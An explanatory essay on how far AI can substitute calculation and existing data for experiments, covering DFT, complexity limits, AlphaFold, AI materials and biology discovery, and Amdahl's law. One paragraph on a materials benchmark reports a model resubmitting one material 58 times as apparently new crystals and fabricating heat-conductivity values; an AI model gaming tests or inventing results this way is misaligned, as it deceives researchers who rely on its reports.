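No current method can guarantee an unseen crystal's band gap to within 1%, however long it runs. Even an exact calculation would describe only a perfect crystal. A real piece of silicon has impurities and defects, and its gap also depends on temperature and pressure. Somebody has to measure those, which is Dynomight's point about situational knowledge.

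Rough calculations still save a great deal of laboratory work. A team looking for a material with certain properties can use a fast method to discard most of several thousand candidates, apply a slower, more accurate one to the rest, and make only the last few. Simulation can also show things that are hard to measure, such as how an impurity moves through a crystal. For these purposes an error of 0.3 eV is often acceptable.

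### What complexity theory rules out

A superintelligence might find a much better approximation than physicists have found. Whether one exists is a mathematical question. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, partly answers it.

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. QMA is the quantum version, in which a quantum computer does the checking and the proposed solution is a quantum state. The hardest problems in QMA are called "QMA-complete", and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in QMA, including everything in NP. Nearly all experts believe no such method exists, even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it.

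Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, applied these ideas to DFT. They considered electrons that hop between the sites of a square lattice and repel each other when two share a site, with a magnetic field that can differ from site to site. They showed that, with the right choice of fields, the electrons' lowest energy encodes the answer to any problem in QMA. If there were a fast way to compute the exact functional, an ordinary computer could use it to find that energy quickly, because the remaining search has no false minima to get stuck in. It could therefore solve every problem in QMA quickly. So the exact functional exists, but there is almost certainly no fast way to compute it for every system.

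The proof relies on magnetic fields that nobody applies to real materials, and it requires greater accuracy as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete acknowledge that much lower accuracy is usually enough and that DFT works very well in practice.

O'Gorman and colleagues removed the magnetic fields and proved that finding the lowest energy is still QMA-complete. But they restricted the electrons to an artificial set of possible states, chosen to encode a hard problem, and their system has no atomic nuclei. They left open whether the problem is hard for electrons around ordinary nuclei, which is the case chemists care about. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) also gives grounds for optimism, since real chemical problems are more restricted than those in the hardness proofs. But Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete showed in *The computational complexity of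 density functional theory* (2013) that even with an approximate functional, DFT is still NP-complete in the worst case.

These worst-case theorems show that no method is likely to be fast on every possible input, but they don't show that any particular material is hard. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, a December 2025 essay, points out that a single molecule can't be hard in this sense, because its size is fixed and some fixed amount of computation will solve it. That amount can still be too large to be practical, as it is for table salt on a grid. But a critic who wants to show that AI can't calculate some material has to study that material, and can't just cite a theorem.

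Another reason to doubt that the hardest cases matter much for replacing experiments is that a lump of matter is itself a quantum system. If no quantum computer could find its lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the lump probably couldn't reach that state either. It would settle into some other state, much as cooling glass fails to crystallise, and an experiment would measure that state.

All these hardness results depend on unproved beliefs about complexity classes, but a limit known as VP ≠ VNP does not. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026, both with computer-checkable versions, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products of the entries. The determinant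 gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes shortcuts possible, while the permanent only adds. For a 100-by-100 table, the determinant takes roughly a million operations, and the standard exact method for the permanent takes about 10^32. VP ≠ VNP implies that no scheme of additions and multiplications can keep the number of operations for the permanent within a fixed power of the table's size.

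In physics, determinants describe electrons that don't interact, and permanents describe identical photons. The theorem applies to any intelligence, but only to exact methods built from additions and multiplications. An AI could still look for good approximations, or for fast methods that work on tables with a special pattern.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, who created Mathematica, argues more broadly in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. He regards everything that happens in nature as a computation, and believes that nearly all complicated systems, including brains and AIs, can perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, no mind can be clever enough to predict what an irreducible system will do without working through the steps.

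This obstacle differs from chaos because it remains even when the starting state is known perfectly. Wolfram's usual example is the cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which a simple rule about neighbouring cells determines each cell's colour at the next step. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, each 64 cells wide. When the network had to continue patterns it had not seen, it got the simple parts right but reproduced the complicated parts only vaguely, and longer training stopped helping much.

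The experiment is weak evidence about AI in general, since the network was tiny by current standards and an AI that can write programs would simply run the rule. The equivalence of complicated systems is also only a conjecture. But some computations certainly have no useful shortcut. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict with little effort. The slow patterns in the atmosphere that weather models can forecast weeks ahead are one example. Science has mostly studied those pockets, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more.

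Irreducibility also doesn't stop a computer from taking the steps faster than nature does. Astronomers can simulate millions of years of planetary motion in a day of computing, without skipping any steps. But the electrons in a crystal change faster than a computer can simulate them. Whether calculation can replace an experiment depends on how much computing each step takes, and that can fall.

### Learned approximations and quantum computers

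The amount of computation needed for accurate calculations has been falling. Until recently, chemists who wanted a more accurate functional for density functional theory (DFT) had to accept one that took more computation. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, trained a neural network called Skala to serve as the functional. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had calculated for small molecules with slow methods that work on the wave function itself. Skala had to learn the rule connecting density to energy well enough to apply it to molecules outside its training data.

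On a standard collection of 55 chemical tests, Skala's average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, slightly better than the 3.2 of the best conventional functional tested. Conventional functionals of that quality took three to six times as long as Skala in the part of the calculation that Luise and colleagues timed. The error must be down to about 1 kilocalorie per mole to predict experiments reliably. Skala reached that for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart, the task for which it had the most training data, but not across chemistry as a whole. Its accuracy kept improving as it was trained on more varied data.

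Skala was trained only on atoms and molecules, so solids were a hard test. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate the band gaps of 15 solids. The average error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA, and was about the same as for some widely used functionals that need more computation. But the atomic spacing calculated with Skala was too small in all ten solids for which they tested it. They suspect this is partly because the training data contained no solids.

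These results support Amodei's view. Better use of data made a calculation more accurate without making it much slower, and most of that data came from other calculations, which required no new experiments. However, the method doesn't cover strongly correlated materials, where it would be most valuable. In these materials, each electron's behaviour depends closely on the others, and the usual approximations fail. Luise and colleagues say that accurate training data for such systems is still too difficult to produce in large amounts.

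Learned force fields save more time by leaving out the electrons. A neural network takes the positions of the atoms and predicts the force on each, so a computer can simulate how thousands of atoms move. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such networks. Berkeley Lab said the resulting models could be about 10,000 times faster than DFT. But they can't be more accurate than the DFT calculations they were trained on, so progress in functionals such as Skala matters for them too.

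AI can also take over the work of setting up simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex simulation method from start to finish, so that more scientists can use it. This saves experts' time, but the computer still has to do the same calculations.

Quantum computers deal with the memory problem by holding the wave function in their own quantum state. Each quantum bit, or qubit, doubles the number of values the state can hold, so 280 perfect qubits would be enough for the 10^84 numbers that describe table salt on the grid. Nobody can read all those numbers out, but a program can use them to estimate an energy. Real qubits make errors, and correcting them takes many more qubits. Even with error correction, some lowest-energy states would be hard to find, according to the QMA results.

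Google reported in 2024 that its latest quantum chip had done in minutes a task that would take the best ordinary computers 10^25 years. Quantum Frontiers argues that this shows little about predicting nature, because the chip's output looked random and nobody could check it. In 2025 Google measured a quantity that is also hard for ordinary computers to calculate but that another quantum computer could check. That is closer to a useful calculation, though it concerned an artificial circuit, not a material. At the end of 2025, the essay still counted the electronic structure of FeMoco as unsolved. FeMoco is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms with which bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia.

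According to the essay, quantum computers will probably be most useful as a source of training data. A material's properties usually change smoothly as its composition or temperature changes, so an ordinary AI could learn from quantum calculations and fill in the cases between them. This seems likely to work for much of chemistry but is less promising near phase transitions, where properties change abruptly. The essay lists these transitions among the unsolved problems. The essay also leaves open whether nature contains quantities that are hard to calculate in typical cases, not just in the worst ones. If such quantities exist, an AI would need a quantum computer each time it predicted one.

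### From a computed material to a made one

Researchers can calculate a material's properties accurately and still not know how to make it. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. A crystal counts as stable here if, according to DFT, it would not lower its energy by turning into other known substances. At the same time, Berkeley Lab presented A-Lab, in which software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and the products were identified with X-rays. The laboratory reported that in 17 days it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

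Chemists soon disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials or contained rare radioactive elements. Another group, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions.

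That mistake arose partly because DFT usually describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, while a hot furnace favours disorder. A-Lab showed that robots could run such experiments day and night, but its weakest part was identifying what they had made.

Newer AI models can do the computing part on their own. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* (2026) asked seven models to find materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, which chipmakers need to stack memory and processors without them overheating. A candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical properties and stiffness, and have a crystal structure that was stable against small vibrations. The models found more than 500 previously unknown materials that passed these tests in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run.

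Each model also had to write recipes for making its materials as thin films. Experts wrote the marking criteria, and a language model applied them after the experts had checked its grading. Only one of the about 500 recipes was plausible. The grader found critical flaws in 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all of those from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Most of the worst recipes gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal structure.

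Some models also cheated. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same crystal, which the software counted as new materials. In another, it made up the heat conductivity values for 15 submissions in a row. An AI that works this way can produce false discoveries as fast as real ones, so someone has to check all of them.

Newer models have replaced those in the test and may write better recipes. The test was also stricter than ordinary research because it judged each recipe as a first attempt. Chemists often fail at first too, then change the temperature or the ingredients and try again. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. Each attempt at a thin film takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so even a model that learned well from failed attempts could learn only as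 fast as the laboratory could run them.

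## How much can be learned from data already collected

Amodei's country of geniuses would start with nearly everything scientists have published. The more it could work out from those results, the fewer new experiments it would have to wait for. People disagree widely about how much a far more intelligent mind could learn this way.

### The falling apple

The boldest claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second, either bright or dim. After a month and a half, the flickers amount to about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. From the first few, physicists work out much of the physics of the universe shown in them. Much later, people learn that aliens in that universe are running Earth as a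 simulation. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access and order proteins that assemble into nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens. The story uses its humans to represent a fast AI and its aliens to represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not be the leading hypothesis. A single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

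An ordinary webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7 million bits, far more than a programmer would need to write out the equations of general relativity, so the amount of data is no obstacle to deducing them. But most of those bits may have nothing to do with gravity. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023) points out that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a cheap one does.

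titotal, a computational physicist, argues that a video of apples would actually point away from Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but two apples fall side by side without visibly moving together. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody films such an experiment by accident.

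Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object below the picture, about 10^25 times heavier than anything in it. More frames of the same fall soon stop helping, because the twenty-first shows almost nothing new. titotal also tricked readers by illustrating the post with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

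The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that a superintelligence would think of the theory. titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe it, and remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations. titotal's question matters more for science, and the short story supports titotal's answer. After the first picture, two theories survive years of study. One treats the picture as a view of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton. A planet of geniuses can't decide between them until the second picture begins, when the first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, count heavily against the automaton.

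### What thought can and cannot settle

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, explains why those physicists got stuck. For two theories A and B and some data D, it says:

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

The left side is the odds on A against B after seeing the data. The first fraction on the right, the prior odds, is how plausible A was relative to B beforehand. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how probable the data are under A relative to B. If the data are ten times as probable under A, the odds shift tenfold towards A. But if both theories give the same probability to everything that anyone has observed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds, however intelligent the reasoner is.

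Only prior plausibility can then favour one theory over the other. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one for "things fall at a constant acceleration", and both fit the video, the odds against relativity are 2^1000 to 1, or about 10^301 to 1. The reasoner would have relativity on its list, as Yudkowsky says, but could not sensibly rely on it. The reasoner would also need infinite computing power, as he acknowledges, so no real AI could reason this way.

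Yudkowsky himself states much the same limit. He writes that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved, and he may be right, but the limit depends on the question. For example, a photograph of a new safe contains plenty of information about the safe's size and colour but none about its combination.

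Sometimes the evidence needed to decide between two theories already exists in other data. Newton's law implies that an apple's acceleration increases by about 3 parts in 10 million for every metre it falls, which is far too little for a webcam to detect. The video therefore can't be used to distinguish his law from a constant force, but the Moon's orbit can. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and its orbit shows that it accelerates towards the Earth about 3,600 times more slowly. Since 3,600 is 60 squared, gravity must weaken with the square of the distance. Greek astronomers knew the Moon's approximate distance and had a very good figure for the length of the month some 1,800 years before Newton made this comparison, though accurate measurements of falling objects dated only from his own century.

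### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and the book's online supplement gives a more realistic example than the apple. In the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that general relativity went eight years without being tested on new data, and that this held up no real scientific progress. It says careful thinkers already knew Einstein was right, because his theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. The test came during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun and found that its gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted.

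Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse, not eight. The eight-year gap dates from 1911, when he used an earlier, incomplete version of the theory to predict that the Sun would bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory doubled the prediction to about 1.7 arcseconds. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test the 1911 figure at an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned them. If they had measured the bending, they would probably have found that Einstein's 1911 prediction was wrong.

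The corrected dates help the supplement's case in one way, since Einstein found his mistake by thinking, before any eclipse could reveal it. They also show the danger of skipping the test, because in 1911 even Einstein had looked at the evidence and reached an answer that was half the true value.

The supplement is right that old evidence counts, because Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether the data came before or after the theory. How much the evidence counts depends on the alternatives. In 1915, Einstein calculated that Mercury's orbit should turn by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and compared this with an observed value of 45, give or take 5. The observation ruled out Newton's theory in its plain form, but astronomers could save the theory by supposing that unseen dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Suppose, for illustration, that the right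 amount of dust could have produced any figure from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The observation was then about seven times as probable under relativity as under the dust hypothesis, because relativity made a definite prediction and the dust could be adjusted to fit. A factor of seven is good evidence, but someone confident enough in Newton's theory could still favour it.

The eclipse tested how much the sun bends starlight, an effect that dust could not easily imitate. Physicists who treated light as particles obeying Newton's laws expected a bend of about 0.87 arcseconds, half of Einstein's new figure, and a little dust would hardly change that. The supplement is probably still right that waiting for the eclipse did little harm. Between 1915 and 1919, theorists had already used the new equations to describe what we now call black holes, gravitational waves and the universe as a whole.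 Nobody was about to build a device that would fail if Einstein was wrong. Engineers eventually needed an answer for navigation satellites, whose clocks run at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground, and the supplement says that they allowed for Einstein being either right or wrong.

It also cites Einstein as proof that a clever person can deduce a great deal from very little data. But Einstein had Newton's laws, the theory of electromagnetism, two centuries of observations of the planets and precise experiments showing that different materials fall at the same rate. He spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. Paying little attention to nuclear physics probably hurt his chances, but he also had no observation like Mercury's orbit that he could use to check which equations were right.

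### Particle physics

Particle physicists are now in much the same position. The Standard Model describes all the known particles and every force except gravity, and it agrees with nearly every collider experiment, but it doesn't explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. Theorists have proposed hundreds of extensions, and they usually choose the masses of the new particles so that existing experiments would have missed them.

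Suppose theory A is the Standard Model and theory B adds a particle with a mass of 100 teraelectronvolts (TeV), about seven times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. The collider couldn't produce the particle, but the particle would slightly alter other results. In a collision at 1 TeV, the change would typically be about (1/100)^2, or 0.01%. If physicists measure the result to within 1%, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio is half the square of 0.01/1, or 0.00005, so the ratio is about 1.00005. To move from even odds to odds of 100 to 1, they would need about 92,000 independent measurements of this precision. In practice the measurements would share errors, so even that many might not be enough.

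Reasoning from existing data can narrow the possible answers before an experiment settles the question. The Standard Model doesn't predict the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle linked to how other particles get their mass. By early 2012, physicists had worked out from the particle's small effects on other measurements that its mass was probably below about 150 billion electronvolts, and direct searches had ruled out anything below 114 billion. That year, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle at 125 billion electronvolts. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, had approved the project in 1994.

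Physicists may also not know the likelihood ratio because a theory's predictions are hard to work out. From 2001, measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, seemed to disagree with the Standard Model, and many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible. By 2025, better supercomputer calculations had brought the Standard Model's prediction into agreement with the measurements, which removed most of the evidence for new particles. An older method still gives a different answer, and theorists don't know exactly why. An AI could do a lot of work of this kind, and some of it would show that the data already favour one theory over another, as Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit did.

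### Protein folding

AlphaFold is the best example so far of an AI finding something valuable in old measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids quickly and cheaply, but measuring a shape can take months or years and often involves growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. For about fifty years they tried to calculate the shape from the sequence, but simulating the forces between the atoms took too much computing for most proteins.

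A contest called CASP has tested such methods every two years since 1994 on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone of the chain to within about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by about 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold avoids simulating how a protein folds by using evidence that evolution has left in DNA. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one of them bigger may stop the protein from working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together. A program can therefore compare the same protein in many species to work out which parts of the chain probably lie close to each other. Biologists already knew this when DeepMind trained a neural network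 to predict accurate shapes from this evidence, using measured structures as examples.

Those examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's American managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing the whole collection would cost about $17 billion. Training the final network took less than two weeks. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured in half a century.

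In 2008, Kelly attacked a scenario in which an AI solved protein folding within hours. That part of the scenario now looks much more reasonable, but only because thousands of people had spent decades filling the archive. AlphaFold 2 is weaker where there is less data. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it usually gives a single shape for a protein that moves between several. Laboratories have measured far fewer moving proteins than still ones. For many other questions in biology, such as how a whole cell will respond to a drug, nobody has collected data this good.

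### A CRISPR-like system in old DNA data

Other archives are large but mostly unread. The biggest databases of protein sequences hold billions of entries and double in size about every four years, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, 2026). Biologists search them with programs that look for relatives of known genes and sort the results by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything odd that the programs' designers didn't think of. An expert reading the DNA might notice these oddities, but no expert has time to read all of it.

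Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic, which set up a biology laboratory in 2026, asked Claude agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search covered 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. The agents picked out about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

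One agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye" while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system it had found consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but it lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

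The company's scientists then tested the array in the laboratory and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data, they found that these RNAs made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after it infected a bacterium. They had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on those RNAs. In late October, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still listed the system's function as unknown.

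Other biologists disputed who had found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who worked on such systems at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already discovered the pattern. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the team's work on the same structures to 2022. The team had discussed its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

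If Mestre is right about priority, the agents rediscovered in a day something specialists already knew. That would still be good evidence of speed, but not of an ability to find things people can't. If he is also right about the guidance, the 21.5 hours don't include some of the human thinking that went into the result. Neither complaint casts much doubt on the claim that existing databases contain systems nobody has described in print.

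Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the result an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology.

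The history of CRISPR supports both views. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. In 2002, biologists who had analysed the neighbouring genes by computer suggested that those genes repaired DNA. Three years later, other researchers searched databases for the sequences between the repeats and found that many matched viral DNA, so some of them proposed that CRISPR was an immune system. In 2007, scientists at the food company Danisco exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses. The survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between their CRISPR repeats, and when the scientists removed those pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance.

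## How far intelligence can shorten experiments

When existing data can't answer a question, someone has to run an experiment and wait for the result. A simple formula shows how much this wait limits an AI that thinks very fast.

### Amdahl's law

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

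The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with several processors, and engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, and a fraction p of it can go s times faster. That part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15), or 2.5. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 3 here, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour even if travel took no time.

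Under this law, a process can become ten times faster only if the part that can't be sped up takes less than a tenth of the original time. Amodei's forecast of decades of progress in biology in five to ten years requires a speed-up of about that size.

### Serial and parallel experiments

A project might need 20 rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If every round takes two weeks of thought and two weeks of waiting, the project takes 80 weeks. An AI that makes the thinking instant would cut this to 40 weeks. The fraction of the time that the AI can speed up, p, is 1/2, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 2.

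But the law assumes the slow part stays the same size. If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only ten rounds, the project takes 20 weeks, a quarter of the original time. If it then finds a test that takes one week instead of two, the project takes ten weeks. Faster thinking can save only the first 40 weeks, but better thinking can save more for as long as the AI can find rounds to cut or shorten.

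Running experiments in parallel can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, and there are 1,024 possible temperatures. A test in the middle of the range rules out half of them, so a chemist who runs one test at a time needs ten rounds. Running three evenly spaced tests at once rules out three-quarters of the range, so five rounds are enough.

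| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Cutting the search from ten rounds to five takes only five extra tests, but cutting it from two rounds to one takes 961 more. A laboratory with unlimited equipment could always do the search in one round, while one with a single furnace would have to rely on choosing each test well.

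The chemist can do this only because the possible answers are known at the start. In exploratory research, one result often suggests the next question. For example, nobody had a particular reason to expose yoghurt bacteria to viruses until scientists had found viral DNA between CRISPR's repeats. A cleverer scientist might have thought of the experiment sooner, or included it among thousands of guesses, but testing them all would require many laboratories.

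### Ways round a slow experiment

The supplement lists several ways for an AI to avoid waiting. Each needs something different from the physical world.

The easiest way to shorten an experiment is to notice that old observations already contain the answer. The supplement's example is AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This takes no new experiments, but it relies on old ones, because somebody had to measure the masses, motors and friction that the simulation uses. Engineers often vary those numbers at random during training, so that the robot still works if the measurements are slightly wrong.

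Another way is to find a faster test that is about as reliable. To learn whether a plastic will last 20 years, an engineer can heat it so that it ages more quickly. But someone must first have watched similar plastics age at normal temperatures to find out how many weeks of heating are equivalent to a year of normal ageing. Heat may also cause damage that would never happen at room temperature. The slow test therefore has to be done at least once, and again when the material is very different.

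An AI could also replace one good test with many quick, unreliable ones. Averaging n results reduces their random error by a factor of √n, so a test with ten times the random error needs 100 repeats to match the original. The repeats can all run at once, given 100 samples and enough machines. But averaging can't remove an error that all the repeats share, such as one caused by a bad batch of chemicals.

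More thought can also get more information out of each test. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A laboratory could find it with ten tests in a single round, instead of testing every sample. It would number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. Each sample goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. A positive test then means that the matching digit of the contaminated sample's number is 1, and a negative test means that it is 0. But the test must be sensitive enough to detect one contaminated sample diluted by about 500 others, and if two samples are contaminated, the results will be misleading.

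Better instruments can shorten every later experiment. The supplement describes two hypothetical bacteria: one that carries the genes for all the drugs a researcher wants to test, so that the laboratory has to make only one organism, and one that takes instructions by radio from a fast AI. Either would take a lot of laboratory work to develop. AI already helps design physics experiments. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) describes systems that arrange lasers, mirrors and detectors into experiments more precise than human designs. The physicist Mario Krenn once left an algorithm running overnight after his team got stuck, and by the next day it had found a working arrangement.

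Building the instrument also takes time, so whether it saves time overall depends on how often people use it. In the 20-round project, a machine that halved each wait would save 20 weeks. If it took 30 weeks to build, the project would finish later than without it, but a field with hundreds of such projects would save far more time than the machine took to build. This is a good reason to expect, as Amodei does, that physical limits will slow AI most at the beginning.

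Finally, an engineer can skip or postpone a test by building something that works whatever the result. The supplement's example is navigation satellites, which were designed to work whether or not Einstein was right. The engineers still ran the test, but they didn't have to wait for the result before launching. After launching a satellite with a caesium clock in 1977, they left Einstein's correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained almost exactly as much time as his theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. Designing for both outcomes was easy because the two theories required only slightly different settings of the same clock. Making one drug that works under ten different theories of a disease is much harder.

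The supplement also contrasts software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because each attempt takes little time or money, whereas the builders of a probe think hard beforehand and give it instruments that they can use for experiments nobody has yet planned. This is good evidence that people can replace trial and error with thought when they have to, but not that they can do so quickly. A probe often takes a decade to design and build, and its engineers spend much of that time testing the parts by shaking them and putting them in vacuum chambers.

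### The Human Genome Project

The supplement's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. According to the supplement, better methods and equipment let scientists map most of the genome in the project's last two years.

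The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, but in June 2000 its scientists announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome. They produced most of that draft in a burst of work that began in 1999, after years spent mapping the chromosomes and improving the technology. The main laboratories had bought large numbers of new automated sequencing machines, and a private company, Celera, was racing them to finish.

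The burst of sequencing was possible because reading DNA is almost entirely parallel. The machines read pieces about 500 letters long, and computers fitted the pieces together by their overlaps. No machine had to wait for another's result, so ten times as many machines could read DNA about ten times as fast. Extra machines would have done very little to speed up a project of 20 rounds in which each round depended on the result of the one before.

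Even with this advantage, the project took 13 years instead of 15, only 1.15 times as fast as planned. This slightly understates the benefit, because the plan already assumed that the technology would improve. Most of the benefit came afterwards. The cost of reading one person's genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the late 2010s.

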